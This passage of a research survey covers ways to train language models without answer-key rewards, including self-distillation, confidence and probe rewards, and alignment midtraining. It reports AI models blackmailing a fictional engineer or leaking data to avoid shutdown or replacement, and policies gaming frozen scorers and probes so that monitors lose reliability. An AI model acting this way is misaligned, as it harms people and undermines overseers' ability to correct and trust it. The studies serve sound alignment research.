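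Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct programs from the self-teacher | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct attempt from the same group, SDPO averaged 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%, and its answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. In shorter programming runs, SDPO scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct attempts alone and 48.3% with both. SDPO needs a model that can use feedback, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model did worse with it than with GRPO.

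### Gains that do not reach new problems

The programming result is weaker than it looks because SDPO's training and test sets contained the same problems. Training used half of each problem's unit tests, and the evaluation used all of them. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's early lead under these conditions, then divided the problems into separate training and test sets. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 steps:

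| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO taught the models to solve the training problems properly, as shown by their programs passing unseen tests, but the skill did not carry over to new problems. LiveCodeBench v6 has only 131 problems, so each half is small and easy to memorise. A larger training set might help SDPO, but models trained with GRPO on the same small set did improve on new problems.

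The pattern was similar in science, where GRPO caught up with SDPO in most subjects after more training. SDPO training in one science also lowered average accuracy by 7.1 to 16.6 points in the other subjects tested, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point.

### Confidence borrowed from a hidden solution

A model expresses less doubt when its prompt contains the solution. On 100 problems of moderate difficulty, Kim and colleagues found that adding a full solution to the prompt cut the average answer from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, and the average number of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from 182.5 to 8.8. A student that learns to match this text becomes equally brief and confident, even though its own prompt doesn't contain the solution. SDPO lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 by about 40% of its starting value, whereas GRPO raised it slightly.

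Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, separated the effect of the hidden solution from that of on-policy distillation. They studied OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), a related method in which the teacher's prompt includes a reference solution from the dataset. It lowered the average score of all five reasoning models they trained on mathematics. For Qwen3-1.7B, they also tried a larger teacher, with and without the solution:

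| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy on three competitions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the solution | 30.8% |

The same larger teacher that helped the student harmed it when given the solution. Where the student reconsidered, the teacher scored words such as "wait" positively without the solution and negatively with it. Models trained by the teacher with the solution checked their work less and backtracked less, even allowing for their shorter answers. The damage was greatest with long token limits. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, these models did as well as before training or better, so a developer who tests only with short limits could miss the damage.

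*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that some students also learned to write phrases such as "the given solution" when the prompt contained only a question.

Shorter reasoning is not always worse. SDPO made answers to science questions shorter and more accurate, at least within the subject it trained on. These questions are multiple-choice, so they may need less exploration than competition mathematics. Kim and colleagues suggest that expressions of doubt matter more when problems are varied or unfamiliar.

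### Teachers that cannot tell right from wrong

For token scores to guide learning, correct answers should on average score higher than wrong ones. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AUC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, the AUC was 0.505, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The five ways of training on these scores reached 24.2% to 33.9% accuracy, while GRPO reached 64.2%.

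On biology questions, where Qwen3-8B's teacher prompt contained the correct answer, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92, and training raised accuracy by about 27%. The two experiments differ in model, method and type of feedback, so they do not show that the subject alone caused the different results. But measuring the AUC takes little compute, and a developer could do it before starting a training run.

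Adhinarta and colleagues found that OPSD's gains in mathematics hardly depended on the solution. Qwen3 models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. OPSD usually pairs a teacher that reasons with a student that answers directly, so the student might gain simply by picking up the habit of reasoning. The researchers varied the teacher and measured how well Qwen3-8B did when answering directly:

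| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 19.3% |
| Reasons at length, with the right solution | 33.1% |
| Reasons at length, with the solution to another problem | 33.2% |
| Reasons at length, with no solution | 44.6% |
| Answers directly, with the right solution | 19.5% |

The student improved only when the teacher reasoned at length, and it improved most when the teacher had no solution at all.

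### Changing the loss

Several groups have tried to fix self-distillation. One proposal builds on DAgger, an older method that Ross and Bagnell developed with Geoffrey Gordon as a remedy for the compounding mistakes of imitation. In DAgger, the learner acts, and an expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, use the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens in place of the expert's single action. Their method, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy

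−Σ π_teacher(a) · log π(a)

at each position, where the sum runs over possible next tokens a. They prove that SDPO's loss can lower the student's reward even when the teacher is better on average. The following example, with invented probabilities, shows how. Each update is a small, idealised step:

| | Excellent answer (reward 1) | Mediocre answer (reward 0.5) | Bad answer (reward 0) | Average reward |
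|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.51 |
| Student after an SDPO step | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0.38 |
| Student after a DistIL step | 15% | 54% | 32% | 0.42 |

SDPO weights each answer by the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for it. The mediocre answer is 60 times less likely under the teacher than under the student, so SDPO strongly suppresses it, and much of its probability goes to the bad answer. DistIL moves each probability towards the teacher's in proportion to the gap between them. It also gives earlier tokens credit or blame for later disagreements, which SDPO does not do.

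In five-hour training runs with Qwen3-8B on four sciences, DistIL averaged 76.1%, SDPO 73.0% and GRPO 71.1%. The researchers also trained models on 738 very hard mathematics problems. GRPO learned nothing because none of its attempts succeeded, while DistIL could learn from the written solutions. On AIME 2025, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with Qwen3-8B.

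This answers part of the criticism. The proof assumes that the teacher is better on the prompts for which it has feedback, and does not cover new problems. DistIL's programming test followed SDPO's setup, so its lead there (48.2% to 46.7%) does not show whether the gains transfer to new problems.

### Changing the feedback or keeping the reward

Another approach is to give the teacher better information. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a larger model copy the correct steps of each attempt word for word and rewrite the wrong ones. Giving the teacher a full reference solution lowered the scores of most tokens, even in correct attempts, because the solution used different wording or another approach. The step-by-step corrections lowered scores mainly around the mistake. Qwen3-1.7B reached 35.8% with these corrections, 30.6% with reference solutions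 and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure. The corrections also came from a larger model, so Qwen3-1.7B was no longer teaching itself.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the emphasis on mistakes. It compared 16 kinds of extra information on three agent benchmarks and found that how much the information helped the teacher solve a task did not reliably predict how much the student would learn. The strength of the signal at the step containing the error was a better predictor.

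Researchers can also alter the teacher's internal activity. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) shifted this activity during training to encourage the teacher to reconsider more and mention the solution less. The trained model reconsidered as often as the original model and was more accurate on competition mathematics than one trained with ordinary self-distillation.

Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, kept GRPO's reward and used the self-teacher only to decide which tokens matter. Their method, SC-GRPO, multiplies each token's update by

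D / (D + c)

where D measures how much a correct attempt in the prompt changes the prediction at that token, and c is the 75th percentile of D in the batch. A token with D equal to c gets half its usual weight, and one whose prediction does not change gets none. The reward still decides whether the token becomes more or less likely, so a confident teacher cannot turn a useful "wait" into a mistake. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 8.1% higher than with GRPO. Five versions that instead added the teacher's distribution to the loss all did worse than GRPO. As in SDPO's test, the programming benchmark reused the training problems, but the AIME problems were new.

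### Which methods still depend on reinforcement learning

DPO can replace reinforcement learning for tone, style and other preferences when the stored pairs cover the behaviour the developer wants. It needs no teacher, but it is a poor substitute when the model must find a solution that nobody has written down. Filtered fine-tuning can find such solutions if the developer keeps generating new answers. It is then a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't penalise failures.

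On-policy distillation has the strongest results, but the teacher has usually been trained with reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4's developers train a separate expert for each field with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then train one student on all the experts' token scores. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learns from more than ten such teachers. These teachers are usually no larger than the student. Distillation combines their skills more easily than one long run of reinforcement learning, in which later stages tend to erode what the model learned earlier. A company that already has a good teacher can train its small models without reinforcement learning, but training the teacher usually still requires it.

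Self-distillation could remove this dependence, but the evidence from mathematics and programming does not yet support using it alone. Even the successful experiments mostly started from Qwen3 models, which had already learned from larger models trained with reinforcement learning. Self-distillation looks more promising for behaviour that a model can already produce when asked. According to Hugging Face, the company Cursor trains its coding model Composer 2.5 this way. The teacher's prompt contains a hint about how to behave, and the student learns to behave that way without the hint. Such a hint does not reveal the answer to a problem, so the student is not trained to write as if it had information missing from its own prompt.

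## Using the model's own confidence or internal features as the signal

Self-distillation needs some outside information, such as an error message or a worked solution, and a developer often has neither. Writing answer keys for thousands of hard questions takes experts a long time, and open research questions have no answer key. Several groups have therefore tried to take the reward from the model itself. Most keep the reinforcement learning update, usually GRPO, and replace only the source of the reward.

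### Three measures of confidence

The simplest signal is agreement. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), trains a model on the same questions it will be tested on, without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the label:

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common answer, otherwise 0

This works only if a program can extract a short final answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed a signal that works for any text. Their method, Intuitor, rewards self-certainty:

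r(y) = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and U is the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The third signal is low entropy:

r(y) = −(1/T) · Σ Hₜ

where Hₜ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position t.

With a vocabulary of four equally likely tokens, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, self-certainty is 2.08 and entropy is 0.17. Rewarding high self-certainty and rewarding low entropy both favour the second case, whether or not the likely token is the right one. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified policy that rewarding self-certainty also lowers entropy, so the two rewards change a model in much the same way.

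### When most of the samples are wrong

Consider again the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77. Suppose five of eight answers forget the 2 and give 75, two give 77, and one wrongly counts 1 as a prime and gives 78. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

| Answer | Samples | With an answer key | With a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 75 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
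| 78 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

Training on the majority vote makes the common mistake, 75, more likely and the correct answer, 77, less likely. If the samples reflect the model's true probabilities and β is 0.5, the optimum of the penalised objective raises the probability of 75 from 62.5% to 92.5% and lowers that of 77 from 25% to 5%.

With a fixed reference model, the optimum does not move. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where each round starts from the latest policy. As long as 75 remains the most common answer, its probability approaches 100%. In the example, a second full round would reduce the probability of 77 to 0.7%, and most groups of eight answers would no longer contain it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this kind of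 failure.

Drawing more samples would not help, because 75 is the model's most likely answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that one kind of error in these labels generally can't be found or corrected without outside supervision. Because a narrow win and a unanimous vote produce the same label, the vote also discards information, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

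### The early gains of 2025

Despite this weakness, the first results were impressive. Majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as training on the test questions with their true answers. On another competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its initial majority votes, so training had done more than teach it to repeat those initial answers.

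Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to "lucky hits", rewards that are correct even though the majority label is wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority label was right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the wrong label and correctly received 0. But whenever the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. When the wrong answers agree with each other, the overall match with the answer key is also poor. In the example with the primes, only one of the eight rewards is correct.

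Some of the gain probably came from better habits, such as keeping answers short. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Many of the original answers may have run on until they were cut off at the 3,072-token limit. Qwen2.5-Math models also improve with random rewards, so DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B is a better example. It is a reasoning model from another family, tested with a much longer limit, and it improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

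Intuitor's results were closer to those of ordinary GRPO. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems:

| Reward | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse in mathematics but carried over better to programming, which was not part of the training.

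### Longer training and collapse

Zhang and colleagues soon found that the gains usually ended after about 20 updates. They trained on internal signals and counted Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on MATH500, including those in the wrong format:

| Updates | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

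After 20 updates, the model would have scored higher on a benchmark that requires the right format, though it was solving no more problems than before. By then it had also begun to use words such as "but" and "wait" less often. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little from this training, presumably because they had less to learn about format.

He et al., several of whom had also worked on TTRL, tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. Training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on true answers, but then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other confidence rewards failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every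 extra token lowers that probability. The entropy rewards produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

The team also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

The starting model largely determines how long training can continue before it collapses. With majority voting, the rewards were almost entirely wrong by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on R1's answers, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute way to choose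 a base model. They say this needs no answer key, but they detect collapse by comparing the rewards with the true ones, which requires an answer key.

Training runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. One run used 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, and the model still improved on AIME 2024 and another competition. These results suggest that test-time training on a small set is fairly safe, but also that some of the improvement has little to do with whether the labels are right.

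The latest work tries to use confidence more selectively. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, report that under Intuitor, two models' validation accuracy fell to zero while their self-certainty rose. Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and compares several bands of this ranking with the same bands in other answers. An answer earns a reward only if it wins enough bands against at least three quarters of its rivals. The table gives average accuracy on 12 benchmarks:

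| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Intuitor | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| SIF | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| GRPO with an answer key | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

SIF's figures come from the end of training, while the other methods' figures come from their best checkpoints, chosen using known answers. SIF therefore holds up better than Intuitor, at least on these small models. SIF also beats training with the answer key on the Qwen models, but this can't be because its reward is more accurate about which answers are right. One possible reason is that confidence still differs within groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, while the answer key gives every answer in such a group the same score.

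### Rewarding the structure of reasoning

*SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, March 2026) ignores both confidence and the final answer. The name stands for structure-aware reinforcement learning. A separate model converts each reasoning step into a vector, and a clustering program groups similar steps, such as planning, calculating or checking. Each group becomes a point on a map, with a line between two points whenever the reasoning moves directly from one to the other. The reward is

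r = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C measures how often two neighbours of the same point are linked to each other. L is the average number of lines on the shortest route between two points. If a model plans, calculates, checks and stops, the map is a chain with C = 0 and L = 4/3, so the reward is 0.43. If it returns to planning after checking, the map becomes a triangle with C = 1 and L = 1, and the reward is 1. The reward is based on studies that found tight clusters and short routes more often in maps of accurate reasoning.

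Training Qwen3-4B on old AIME problems with this method raised its average on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.5% to 72.2%. Training with an answer key raised it to 71.7%, and majority voting raised it to 71.1%. With one run per method, these differences are too small to rank them. The answer key did better than this method with Qwen3-8B (71.2% against 70.2%) and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (23.3% against 20.7%).

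SARL's results on open-ended requests are more interesting because these requests have no majority answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, SARL raised Qwen3-4B's score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, from 29.9 to 40.3, while DPO on preference pairs reached only 30.3. The gain was about half as large with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, which suggests that part of it is specific to GPT-4o's scoring.

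A model could in principle earn full reward by switching between kinds of step without making progress. This was still rare at the end of training, when only 0.14% of answers to AIME 2025 problems had every group linked to every other. Another test sampled 256 answers per problem from the untrained model and picked the one with the best structure. Accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, exactly the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 256. A score that never checks the mathematics would be unlikely to find a correct answer every time one existed. It may partly have identified answers that finished in time, since the untrained model's answers averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192 allowed in training.

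### Reading the reward from internal activity

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't express well. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used this information to reduce hallucinations, or invented facts. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

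Gemini 2.5 Pro first picked out factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web search. Probes were then trained to predict the results of these checks from Gemma's internal activity. During reinforcement learning, whenever the probes flagged a claim, the policy had to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, scored the retraction or correction. The reward multiplied this score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so that an unreadable or irrelevant reply would receive little reward.

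The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place and 13 from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer. Without these insertions, the reduction was 31%. The original model achieved about the same reduction with the probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, so much of the benefit comes from running the monitor during use.

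The team estimated that rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had checked every correction. With 256 candidates, the probes were also nearly 15 percentage points better at selecting good corrections than Gemma was when asked to grade them in words. Unlike majority voting, this method does not rely on the model alone, because the probes learned what counts as a false claim from Gemini and the web.

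### Training against a probe

Training a policy against a probe can make the probe unreliable in two ways. The policy may change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects false claims, or it may learn to write text that scores well without being true. Prasad and colleagues guard against the first by running the probe on a copy of the original model, which reads the policy's text and whose parameters stay fixed during training.

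A policy scored by a frozen copy of the model can still learn to produce text that the copy scores too highly. When Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with a frozen model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to add an already solved problem to each answer. The frozen model gave the added text very high confidence, and accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the policy prevented this in their runs, but later studies found collapse with updated scorers too.

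Goodfire saw no such exploitation in 360 training steps, and the probes worked as well on the trained model's activity as they had before training. Gemini's checks confirmed the improvement, but Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels, so the policy could have exploited mistakes shared by Gemini and the probes. The team also audited examples by hand, and acknowledges that longer training might change the result.

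Hochberg's reanalysis of coding models suggested that, even after a successful run, a developer who trains a model on a probe can no longer treat that probe as an independent monitor. The developer would need a second one that isn't used to train the model and is itself trained on different labels.

### Testing whether a signal adds information

Before training, a developer can test the signal on a sample of problems with known answers and check separately the problems where the majority answer is wrong. An average over all problems can hide a failure on these, because the confident answer is usually right on easy problems. In the example with the primes, a signal that adds information should score the two answers of 77 above the five answers of 75.

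Some signals could pass this test because checking an answer is easier than finding it. In experiments by He and colleagues, small Qwen models trained on a puzzle that involved combining given numbers to reach a target, and judged their own solutions. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit the judge and the reward became less accurate, but its accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. Using a program to do the arithmetic would be safer still. The partial credit that helped in the experiments by Clay and colleagues was both detailed and correct. Self-certainty is detailed, since it covers every token, but nothing ensures that it is correct.

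A training run that rewards the model using its own confidence or internal features needs two controls. One copy of the model should train on the same prompts with random rewards, and another with a reward only for format and length. If all three improve equally, the confidence or feature signal has contributed nothing. The runs should include models outside the Qwen family and continue past the early peak in performance.

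The most demanding test is whether the trained model solves new problems that the original could not solve in many attempts. SARL offers some evidence that it can. After training, Qwen3-4B solved 24 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, up from 15. None of these problems were in the training set. But if the original model often ran out of tokens, it may have been able to solve some of the nine additional problems. Repeating the test with a much higher token limit would settle this.

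## Teaching through documents and explanations, or training predictors without reward

Rewards based on confidence or internal features still train a model to raise a score. A developer can influence a model's values without a score by choosing some of the text it learns to predict. Training on stories, articles and explanations about AI systems shapes how the model predicts an AI will behave, and these predictions carry over into post-training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more radical change called Scientist AI, a system that would be trained to explain and predict the world and never to pursue reward.

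### How text can settle what the reward leaves open

Suppose a model is trained on a document in which an AI system learns it will be shut down and helps with the handover. If a later prompt tells the model that it is an AI assistant in a similar situation, it tends to continue in the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls a base model's tendency to behave well or badly in such a role its alignment prior.

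The prior matters most when two motives earn the same reward, because training then leaves the odds between them unchanged. A reward that favours the wrong motive can outweigh the effect of the documents. Suppose documents have made an honest motive four times as likely as a reward-seeking one. If reward-seeking earns 1 more unit of reward and β is 0.5, the optimum of the penalised objective makes reward-seeking about 1.8 times as likely as honesty.

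Developers can add such documents throughout pre-training or during midtraining, a shorter stage of next-token training just before post-training. Other language models usually write the documents.

### Changing what pre-training text says about AI

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of this text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

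| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the added documents | New scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. The scenarios covered in the training text are an easy test, because the text averaged about 2,800 documents on each. The textbook scenarios are more convincing, although they had the same two-choice format.

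The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers may not need to restart training from scratch, because adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding ten times as many throughout. Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

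Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on a similar amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

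On the original two-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In five of seven chat-format tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved similarly. Each did better than the other in one of the remaining two, and both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. In agent tasks, the three copies' average scores were statistically indistinguishable. This may be because training on stories about AI misbehaviour helps the model recognise the subject, whether the AI in them ends up behaving well or badly.

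This result weakens the case for relying only on stories about good behaviour. It does not show whether documents make later safety training more effective, because the experiment did not include that training.

### Explaining a specification before showing examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested that combination. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. The researchers trained base models on synthetic documents about a spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tuned them on conversations consistent with the spec.

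In a toy experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B read different documents, then learned the same cheese preferences from the same conversations, for example that cream cheese is better than Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the second copy's by a liking for American things. After training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The conversations fitted both values equally well, so the documents determined which value each copy learned.

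The more serious test put models in charge of a company's email. Each model discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned actions | Qwen3-32B, misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
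| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a baseline modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, without that method's reinforcement learning stage, so the table does not compare training on documents against reinforcement learning. The spec also specifically addressed self-preservation, the motive the test was designed to provoke. Leaving self-preservation out of the spec would have made the test of generalisation harder.

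With enough conversations, fine-tuning with written reasoning did as well as the method that also used documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With 80,000 conversations, both methods brought Qwen3-32B close to zero misaligned actions. For that model, the documents mainly reduced the number of conversations needed, by a factor of about 10. This could still be valuable when good demonstrations are scarce, though the comparison doesn't count the resources needed for the documents.

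Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into more detailed rules and was as long as the one with explanations. Both longer versions reduced misaligned actions, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

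### Anthropic's diagnosis of blackmail

Anthropic had reason to investigate this kind of training after it found in 2025 that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. According to a short summary of Anthropic's later work, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of the blackmail. The rewards for good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, training for capabilities might have had bad side effects, or safety training might have missed this kind of situation and left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training. The paper concludes that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was chat without tools, whereas the test made the model an agent with access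 to email. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in such stories often do.

Several experiments support this account. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the Claude character. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories did not target the test scenarios. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its alignment training on another model, misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

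The evidence shows more clearly that safety training had a gap than where the behaviour came from, since good stories could help whatever the original cause. Alignment kept improving in the later reinforcement learning runs, but those runs used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they are weak evidence about whether rewards for capabilities contributed. In o3, capabilities training did increase reasoning about graders, so its role should be tested separately for each model.

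### Reasons instead of examples alone

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which the model had behaved well. This had little effect. They then generated new responses with an instruction to think carefully about ethics and transparency, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses made the right choice and also discussed the model's values. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

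| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good choices only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, choices with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant recommends what to do and explains why. Although the test is very different, because the AI itself has to act, training on this data worked as well as training on a dataset of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

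Most of the benefit depended on editing the responses. Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. The gain may therefore come as much from better responses as from the conversations' subject.

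Training a model directly on scenarios that resemble a test can make the test useless as a warning without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the constitution's content more reliably than conversations with the same information. Some stories showed the reasons for a character's actions by narrating its inner life, such as how it handled self-criticism or set boundaries. But the models did not fully adopt the described character. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

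To test whether the gains last, the team prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were also trained on the constitutional documents, and two of these were then trained on conversations about harmlessness or Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, on tests of both misconduct and admirable behaviour. However, the reward in this experiment favoured the same behaviour as the documents.

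### When the training data disagree with the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with earlier training. It used an invented world where an AI assigns trading crews to jobs. Some documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, with rules such as giving work to the qualified crews who have had the fewest jobs, while others described dispatchers who choose the most profitable option.

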